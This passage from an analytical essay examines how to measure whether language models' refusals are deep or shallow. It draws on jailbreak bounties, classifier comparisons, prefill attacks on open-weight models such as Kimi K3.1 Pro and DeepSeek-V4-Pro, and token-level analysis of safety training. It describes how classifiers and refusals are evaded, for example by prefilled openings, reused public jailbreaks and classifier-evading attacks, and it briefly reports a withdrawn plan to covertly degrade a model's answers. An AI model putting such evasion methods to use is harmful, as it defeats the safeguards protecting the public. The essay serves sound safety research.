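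Judging errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of safe replies as harmful, 95% of requests will appear to have succeeded at least once after 1,000 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand. Researchers running a large automated study can't review every flagged reply, but they can check a sample from the hardest requests, where false alarms are most likely to outnumber harmful replies.

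### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A developer that finds no failures in 1,000 test queries may still want to know what to expect from 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base their forecasts on near misses. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they measure each query's probability of getting a harmful reply, not just whether one reply was harmful.

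They convert each query's probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score belongs to roughly a one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest to a one-in-100 query. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggest that near the top the scores will fall on a straight line:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = c\,\psi + d$$

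where $1/n$ is the fraction of queries that score at least $\psi$. The researchers fit $c$ and $d$ to the top ten and extend the line to the one-in-100,000 query.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

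The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is tiny. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply. A model with a small chance of failing on any query could pass every ordinary test and still fail regularly once millions of people use it.

A test that finds no jailbreaks could be more informative if it also recorded near misses. Timm and colleagues' automated sweep found no universal jailbreaks of the two best-defended systems, but it recorded only whether each variant passed a threshold. If the most successful variants had come close to that threshold, a larger pool would probably contain some that passed. There would be less reason to expect this if no variant had ever drawn a harmful reply. The developer is best placed to run this analysis, because outsiders usually can't see the model's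 probabilities and would have to sample many replies to each query.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who start asking new kinds of questions. Their method can estimate how many more flaws of a familiar kind will appear, but it cannot forecast whether a model will resist an unfamiliar kind of attack, and that resistance is the main sign of a deep disposition.

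### Counting computation instead of attempts

The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when some kinds of attempt take far more computation than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot attack success against the total computation used, which they call a risk-compute curve. The total includes computation by the target model, any attacking model and the judge. They find the computation needed for attacks to succeed on half of the requests from each curve.

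They applied this to ten models with three attacks: one searches for a prompt using the model's parameters, one has another model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and one uses ready-made templates. On a model with no safety training, all three succeeded on every request within ten steps, so comparing success rates at ten steps would show no difference between them. But to succeed on half the requests, the parameter search needed 59 trillion calculations per request, while the templates needed 9 trillion.

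The measure can make a large model look safer than it is. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the parameter search needed 20 times as much computation on the larger one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query to it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. Some of it seems to reflect better resistance, because the search's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one. The success rate of the templates, which need little computation, fell only from 99% to 94%.

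The price of a jailbreak in Timm and colleagues' sweep has a related problem, since it depends on what the company charges per query. Both measures are useful for judging whether an attack is worth an attacker's money. The number of attempts is usually a better measure of the model's disposition, as long as the testers use the same attack throughout.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Developers who repair each jailbreak they learn about are counting on the supply to run out. Software companies have relied on the same assumption for decades, and researchers have tested it. Suppose a program starts with $V$ flaws, people repair each one they find, and every remaining flaw is equally likely to be next. Then the rate of discovery at time $t$ is

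$$\text{rate} = V k\, e^{-kt}$$

where $k$ reflects how quickly people find any given flaw. With 100 flaws and $k = 0.5$ per year, discoveries start at 50 a year and drop to about 18 a year after two years. If the rate stays constant instead, the supply is so large that repairs hardly reduce it.

In 2005, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate over long periods. This mattered because publishing a flaw also helps attackers. Let $q$ be the chance that a criminal would have found the flaw anyway, $C_{\text{pub}}$ the cost of attacks after publication, and $C_{\text{priv}}$ the extra cost of secret attacks before it. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

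$$q\,(C_{\text{priv}} + C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}$$

If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, $q$ has to be above 80%. With a nearly endless supply, the chance that a criminal finds the same flaw would be far lower.

A year later, Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, using seven and a half years of data on the OpenBSD operating system. They separated flaws in the original code from those introduced in later versions, since flaws in new code could otherwise hide the depletion of old ones. The original code accounted for 62% of the reported flaws, and they found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in it decreased over time, though slowly. In a note on his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment says that depletion started later and went more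 slowly than he had first estimated.

The two results are compatible. Rescorla's data were consistent with a constant rate but didn't prove it, and depletion that takes years to appear is easy to miss. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure with time, but that today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. A product can therefore improve for decades because people remove old flaws, even if new code is no more secure. Similarly, developers could repair a long series of jailbreaks in a chatbot without deepening its disposition to refuse harmful requests.

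A falling rate of discovery can also mean that people have stopped looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and fewer for two other projects. For Mozilla, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the count of fixes partly tracks the size of the workforce. To test whether flaws are running out, a researcher needs the number found per hour of work, which public records rarely include.

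Maillart and colleagues (2017) found that a bug bounty hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same bounty program drops quickly, faster than rewards can reasonably rise to make up for it. Hunters therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programs, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. When reports to an AI developer's bounty program dwindle, flaws may have become rarer, or the best hunters may have moved on to a competitor's new model.

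### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The software researcher Marcel Böhme treats kinds of flaw the way ecologists treat species. An ecologist who keeps catching butterflies of species seen only once before has probably missed many others. The same reasoning gives an estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of flaw:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The chance that the next attack reveals a new kind of jailbreak is about $f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If testers send 1,000 random attacks to a model and 8 kinds turn up exactly once, that chance is about 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. With a count as small as 8, the true chance could easily be half or double that.

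This works because a test set aside at random from the 1,000 would have been a new discovery only if its kind appeared in none of the other 999, which is true of exactly 8 tests.

The estimate can distinguish a model with sparse flaws from one with many, even when both have the same attack success rate. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed on each of two models. On the first, all 40 exploit the same weakness, so $f_1$ is zero and a single repair might stop them all. On the second, each success is of a different kind, so $f_1$ is 40 and the next attack has an estimated 4% chance of revealing another kind. Repairing all 40 weaknesses would barely help the second model, because nearly all later successes are likely to be of new kinds.

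An estimate of zero offers limited reassurance, because 1,000 failed tests, as in Timm and colleagues' sweep, are still consistent with a true chance of about 0.3%. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of flaw remain undiscovered. A 0.8% chance could come from a few fairly common kinds, or from thousands of extremely rare ones, which would be much harder for a developer to repair.

Testers also have to decide which jailbreaks count as the same kind. A practical rule is to group two together if a repair made for one also stops the other. The tests also have to be random draws from a fixed pool. An expert who changes approach after each failure isn't drawing at random, so the formula needs some adjustment before it applies to expert red-teaming.

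Comparing two independent teams works better when the attackers are experts. If one team finds 20 kinds of jailbreak, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the first team has found a third of what the second found. If it has also found about a third of all the kinds that exist, there are about 60. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The overlap also gives a rough value for Rescorla's $q$, the chance that somebody else would find the same flaw.

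### Where the comparison with software fails

When programmers repair a flaw, they usually change only a few lines. Ozment and Schechter found that 61% of the code in OpenBSD at the time predated the first version they studied and had not changed since. People could search the same code for years, leaving fewer and fewer flaws to find. But retraining a language model can shift parameters throughout the network, so it can introduce new flaws while fixing old ones.

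Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. When another model rewrote the prompts, the extra training lowered the attack success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75%. When the attacker used the model's parameters to search for a prompt, the success rate was higher with the extra training, at 67% compared with 36%. They suggest that the training had used attacks written in ordinary language, while the parameter search finds strings that look nothing like it. The training made the model more resistant to familiar attacks but more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect from a deeper disposition.

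Training for other purposes can also undo earlier gains. The same researchers followed one model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. After it had learned from example conversations, templates succeeded on 50% of the requests within ten steps. The figure rose to 67% after training on preferences and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A count of remaining flaws made after the first of these stages would have been badly out of date by the last. These are small open-weight models, and a large developer would probably test for such a loss and train against it before release.

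A new model therefore has a largely new set of flaws, and years of searching its predecessors do little to deplete them. Some flaws carry over, because attacks often transfer between models and developers may keep the same classifiers when they replace the model behind them. Depletion is more plausible for a classifier that stays in place for a year than for a model retrained every few months.

In Rescorla's analysis of software flaws, much of the damage comes from users who are slow to install repairs after a flaw becomes public. A company that hosts its own AI model avoids this problem because it can repair the model for everyone at once, so finding and fixing flaws can be worthwhile even if there are very many of them. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage, since they can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

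A developer would need to run two tests after retraining to find out whether it removed flaws or moved them. One repeats the old jailbreaks, and the other uses a fresh random sample of attacks from the same pool as before. Suppose 8 kinds of jailbreak each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests of the old model, and none of the old model's jailbreaks work on the new one. If 8 new kinds each appear once in 1,000 fresh attacks, the flaws have mostly moved. If only one does, the flaws have probably become rarer, at least among attacks like those in the pool.

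## Tests with and without added classifiers

A developer can find out how much of a system's protection comes from its classifiers by running the same attacks with the classifiers on and then off.

### The same attacks, twice

In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without added classifiers, using 10,000 synthetic attacks that sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training, and the model with classifiers refused over 95% of those too.

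The 86% depends heavily on how the researchers chose the attacks. They included many of the most effective ones known for getting around safety training and threw out any that failed on a model without it, so the 14% that failed on Claude were stopped by its safety training. That training was far more effective against harmful requests in plain form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of them in Hughes and colleagues' tests.

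Anthropic replayed prompts from its first bounty and got a similar figure. About 16% of the prompts worked on a version of the model without safety training, 14% on the ordinary model, 2% once the researchers added an input classifier, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Safety training stopped roughly one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The selection of prompts matters here too, because the entrants had written them to beat a safety-trained Claude.

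The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Anthropic set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within a cap on wrongful refusals. A company can also loosen a filter after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Any resulting change in how often biology attacks work would come from the filter alone.

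### A cheaper successor

The first classifiers evaluated requests and replies separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which evaluates each reply together with its request. A screen that uses very little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% below the first system's 0.38%. Much of that drop doesn't come from the new design. When the researchers rebuilt the old design, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic.

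Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for one method that would get the system to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got answers to all eight. One attack got answers to more than five, which Anthropic counts as a high-risk find, and it took 30 hours to discover.

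| Design | Model behind it | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per million | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5 |

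The final system had only one find, which is too few to rank it. If it were exactly as hard to break as the oldest design, a split at least as favorable as 1 against 13 would still occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the oldest design only 4% or 5% of the time. So reading requests and replies together probably helped, but the order of the newer designs is uncertain. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

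The model behind the classifiers also changed, except between the second and third designs. Anthropic doubts that this affected the first comparison much, because its 2025 tests had shown that the classifiers were the main source of robustness. That is reasonable for models released within a few months of each other. But it assumes that the newer models' own refusals had not become much stronger, so the table can't be used to find out whether they had.

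### What a single total can't show

Let $m$ be the share of attacks that get past the model, and $c$ the share of those that the classifiers then let through. The success rate against the whole system is

$$\text{overall rate} = m \times c$$

In the 2025 comparison, $m$ was 86% and the overall rate was 4.4%, so $c$ was about 5%. Now suppose a later system has an overall rate of 1% on the same attacks. Very different changes could have produced it:

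| What changed | Past the model | Let through by the classifiers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the 2025 system) | 86% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Only the classifiers | 86% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Only the model | 20% | 5.1% | 1% |
| Both | 41% | 2.4% | 1% |
| Better classifiers, weaker model | 95% | 1.05% | 1% |

The overall rate is the same in the last four rows, so it can't show whether the model's disposition became deeper, stayed the same or got worse.

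The 20% figure also assumes that the two layers are independent, so that the classifiers still let through 5.1% of whatever gets past the improved model. Counting attacks shows what happens without that assumption. Of the original 10,000, 8,600 got past the model and 440 got past both layers. If the classifiers stay the same and only 100 attacks now succeed, the model must have started refusing 340 of those 440. The overall rate doesn't show how the model handles the other 8,160, because the classifiers block them whatever it does. The model's own failure rate is 82.6% if it still yields to all of them and 1% if it now refuses them all.

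So a narrow repair aimed at the few hundred attacks that get past the classifiers could look like a large general improvement. A real general improvement could also go unnoticed, because the overall rate would stay at 4.4% if training taught the model to refuse thousands of crude attacks that the classifiers were already catching.

Time-to-jailbreak also depends on whether an expert can see which layer stopped an attempt. If they can, they can defeat the layers one at a time, and the two search times roughly add up. If they see only a refusal, they need a single attempt that beats both. With an independent one-in-100 chance at each layer, the first expert needs about 200 attempts and the second about 10,000. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt could therefore greatly increase time-to-jailbreak without any change to either layer.

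A developer can avoid the independence assumption by recording, for every attack, both whether the bare model complies and whether the classifiers would have blocked the exchange. This is technically feasible, since Anthropic has already run its final system on a month of live traffic, flagging exchanges without blocking them.

### Model-only results over several generations

The most useful published example is Anthropic's test of prompt injection in Claude's browser extension. Anthropic used an adaptive automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each scenario. It reported the attacker's success rates against four models, each with no safeguards, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones. The last column is the rate with improved safeguards divided by the rate with none.

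| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards | Share let through by improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 18% |

The rate falls from 10.8% for Sonnet 4.5 with the original safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, a factor of 7.7. The better model accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and the better safeguards for about 5.5, whichever change is calculated first. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.

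The last column would be constant if the layers were independent. It varies only from 14% to 20%, so independence is a fair approximation for the improved safeguards. The original safeguards let through about 78% of the attacks that got past the two Sonnet models and 95% of those that got past Opus 4.5. Opus may have learned to resist the attacks those safeguards used to catch, though sampling error could explain much of the difference.

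Later results are less consistent. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's figures, gives single-attempt success rates on computer use of 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model.

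Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, and that added safeguards closed the gap. Someone who tested the model only with those safeguards would have missed the decline.

A prompt injection can succeed because the model doesn't recognize the attack or because it isn't disposed to refuse, so openly malicious requests are a better guide to refusal. Anthropic gave four models two sets of these requests, one for coding and one for computer use, without jailbreaks. The coding test included the product's standard instructions to the model, and the computer-use test ran without mitigations.

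| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.1% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious coding requests but worse at refusing malicious computer-use tasks. Anthropic attributes the worse score mainly to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without considering whether its purpose might be harmful. The computer-use test has only 112 tasks, so some of the drop may be noise. Still, if a general disposition to refuse harmful requests had deepened between the two versions, both scores should have risen.

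Progress then resumed with Opus 5, which Anthropic found did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across its tests of agents, with the largest gains against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but wrongly refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI's model-only results were also uneven. Severe biology refusals fell slightly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 before GPT-6 Astra made large gains. Models without added classifiers seem to be getting better at refusing, but with reversals that don't show up in the figures for guarded systems.

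### When a different model answers

With Claude Fable 5, it can be hard to tell which model a tester has broken. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when the safeguards trigger, which happens in under 5% of sessions. The successor, Fable 5.1, works similarly. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Those failures are evidence about the fallback's disposition, but only weak evidence about Fable's.

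Reco, a security vendor, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety scores in its tests, but in different ways. Opus usually explained why it was declining. Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus, which suggests that a filter often acted before Fable could answer.

The safeguards also distort measurements of ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. According to paddo, hacking safeguards caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

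Running the same attacks on both Fable and Mythos would measure the effect of the extra safeguards, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still the same model. Only Anthropic and approved organizations can use Mythos, so one of them would have to run the test.

### Bans, repairs and missing knowledge

Like classifiers, account bans can make an attack take more work without changing the model's disposition. Suppose a search takes 1,000 attempts, the system flags 90% of them, and the company bans an account after 20 flags. Each account then lasts about 22 attempts, so the attacker needs about 45 accounts. If each account takes ten minutes to set up, the bans add 7.5 hours, which is longer than the whole search took in the UK AI Security Institute's headline test.

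Fast repairs shorten the time a jailbreak is useful. An attacker who needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and loses it after 10 hours of use, has a working one a fifth of the time. If the repair took 160 hours, the attacker would have one four-fifths of the time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes one such repair, the classifier that Anthropic added after the US government's export controls. It was in place 19 days after the controls began, and paddo reports that the underlying model had not changed.

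A developer can also change the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. In Anthropic's tests on conversations about disordered eating, Opus 4.8 without a system prompt failed on 2.01% of risky requests, down from 2.93% for Opus 4.7. On Claude.ai, which has a system prompt, Opus 4.8 failed on 0.20%. The failure rate therefore fell by about a third between models, and the system prompt appears to have prevented nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Comparing Opus 4.7 without a system prompt to Opus 4.8 on Claude.ai would greatly overstate how much the model itself improved.

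Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training affects what the model can do more than what it is willing to do. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot had left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that model is relatively weak at hacking and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

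Whether such a change looks like better refusal depends on how the test scores answers. If a test counts only attacks that end in a working exploit, a model that always agrees to help but often fails will look safer than one that always agrees and succeeds. Anthropic's bounty rule avoided this by comparing each answer with those of an unprotected version of the model. If both versions lack the knowledge, the unprotected version sets a lower standard, so the comparison still measures willingness to help.

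### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

A jailbreak can also damage the answer it obtains. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbreaking them and checking the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

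The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was measured only on questions the model answered, so that refusals would not inflate it. The tax was 92% in one case, but other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused mathematics problems reworded around harmful themes. Two attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, and jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

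Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger Claude models did lose less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, which a stronger model is better at reading, while the attacks that reduced Llama's accuracy most had another model rewrite the prompt.

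Even a small tax can matter for a long project. If ten steps all have to be right and the losses are independent, a 7.7% tax cuts the chance of complete success to 45% of what it would have been, and a 33.1% tax cuts it to about 2%. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average.

These results complicate the attribution calculation. Heavily disguising a request can get it past a classifier but leave a weaker model unable to answer it well, so the classifier protects partly by forcing attackers to use disguises. A stronger model can understand the disguised request, so more useful answers get past the same classifier. Changing only the model can therefore raise $c$, even if the new model is no less likely to refuse.

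The strongest attackers lose very little of the model's capability. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. The attack evaded the classifier on 92–100% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by about 2%. The evasion rate measures only the classifier, because an exchange would count as unblocked even if the model itself refused. The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions, so neither number measures how often Claude would have answered the harmful ones.

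### Filters that read the model's internal activity

The cheap screen in Constitutional Classifiers++ is a probe, a small formula that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. At each token it calculates

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

where $a$ is a long list of numbers describing the activity, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set it off. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the larger classifier's.

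On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe alone did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers.

A probe doesn't alter the model's replies until it blocks one, so it counts as an outside safeguard, and a tester can switch it off to measure the model alone. But its success is also evidence about the model, because if a probe can catch a jailbreak while the model is complying, the model's internal activity contains information about the harm, and the model fails to use that information to refuse. That is a shallow disposition in the sense of *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Some of the information may be cruder than a recognition of harm, though, because the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate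 classifiers did.

Probes also make it harder to change one layer of defense at a time. The same ordinary classifier can guard two generations of a model, but a probe's weights fit the internal activity of one particular model, so developers have to train a new probe for each. If the guarded system improves, the new model may refuse more, or its internal activity may be easier for a probe to read. Tests of the model alone can still detect a change in refusals, but testers can't run the old probe on the new model to isolate the effect of more readable activity.

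Steering goes further and changes the model's internal activity while it works. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic planned to use steering and altered prompts to make Fable 5 worse at helping develop frontier AI models, without telling the user. The company withdrew the plan within 48 hours, after strong criticism. An outside tester of such a system would see a weak answer with no sign of a block, and could easily mistake the intervention for the model's own reluctance or lack of skill.

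## Tests on open-weight models and on models' internals

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, read its internal activity and change its parameters. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's own interface. If an attack on a downloaded copy run without filters fails, the model itself must have refused or been unable to help, because there was no classifier to block the attack. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that developers of open-weight models have to rely mainly on safety training.

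Testers can still lose this advantage by changing too much at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the developer's hosted version of Kimi K3, which had a filter on, with the official weights run without the filter on another company's machines. But only the hosted version reasoned before answering, so a difference between the two could come from the reasoning or the filter.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

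Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the weights by November 4, 2026. On November 9, FAR.AI published a stress test, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for harmful help, but with up to 99.4% of requests when the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. This worked in every domain they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

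This is a prefill attack. In the detective example, someone would write "The murderer was" at the start of the chatbot's reply and let the chatbot finish the sentence.

We can learn almost nothing about depth from the 0.3%, because a model with a deep disposition and one with a shallow habit would both refuse nearly all direct requests. The 99.4% is much more informative because one fixed text worked on almost every request. The testers didn't need to find a separate weakness for each one, and the model didn't keep refusing even some especially dangerous subset.

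The test may be unfair because a language model continues text, and text that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply, so the attack may skip the point at which the model would have refused. People never have to continue a sentence someone else began for them in this way. I think this is some reason not to call the model badly disposed, but a weaker reason not to call its refusal shallow, because the model runs a new computation for each later token and could start refusing at any of them, as some models do.

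FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier found a similar gap without always writing the model's answer. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three attacks then succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
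| Public jailbreak for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| New attack using written instructions | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| New prefill attack | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The testers used DeepSeek's official interface rather than a downloaded copy, but that matters little here, because a hosted system can give harmful help only if the model behind it complies, whatever filters the company is running. A failed attack would be ambiguous, since either the model or a filter could have stopped it.

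The first attack had circulated on social media as a way to break DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model every time. A deeper disposition to behave safely, fewer flaws or outside safeguards should each have stopped it, so its success is evidence against all three.

If DeepSeek had blocked the public jailbreak, which took 15 minutes, the quickest remaining attack would have taken 45 minutes. If it had blocked that attack too, the time would have risen to 150 minutes, even though the third attack would have been no harder than before.

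### How common the weakness is

In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tried prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and 23 kinds of prefilled opening, with five variants of each. An attack counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the answer as strongly helpful. They also sent each request 115 times without an opening, matching the number of attempts in the attack, to separate the effect of the openings from the effect of repetition.

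An attacker who could use every opening succeeded on nearly 100% of requests against almost all of the large recent models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most robust, with a 75% attack success rate. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were less robust.

Kimi-K2-Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had one of the best records on plain requests, yet the most effective kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro had similar results. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but there's no sign that Moonshot's training between the two models reduced this weakness.

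It is harder to say whether DeepSeek's models have become better at refusing plain requests. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests Struppek and colleagues repeated 115 times. A constant 1.5% chance of a harmful answer per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, so a test that sent each request only once could have made the older model look nearly as safe as V4-Pro, which had a perfect record.

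### The first few words

Researchers had an explanation for this pattern two years earlier. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. They compared chatbots from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with the versions that had not yet had safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answer, one token at a time, and measured how differently the two predicted each next token:

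$$D_k = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to token $k$, and $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to a possible next token $y$. If safety training has changed nothing at that position, $D_k$ is zero. Across 330 harmful requests, $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterward. Once a harmful answer was under way, the model's predictions of the next token were similar with and without safety training.

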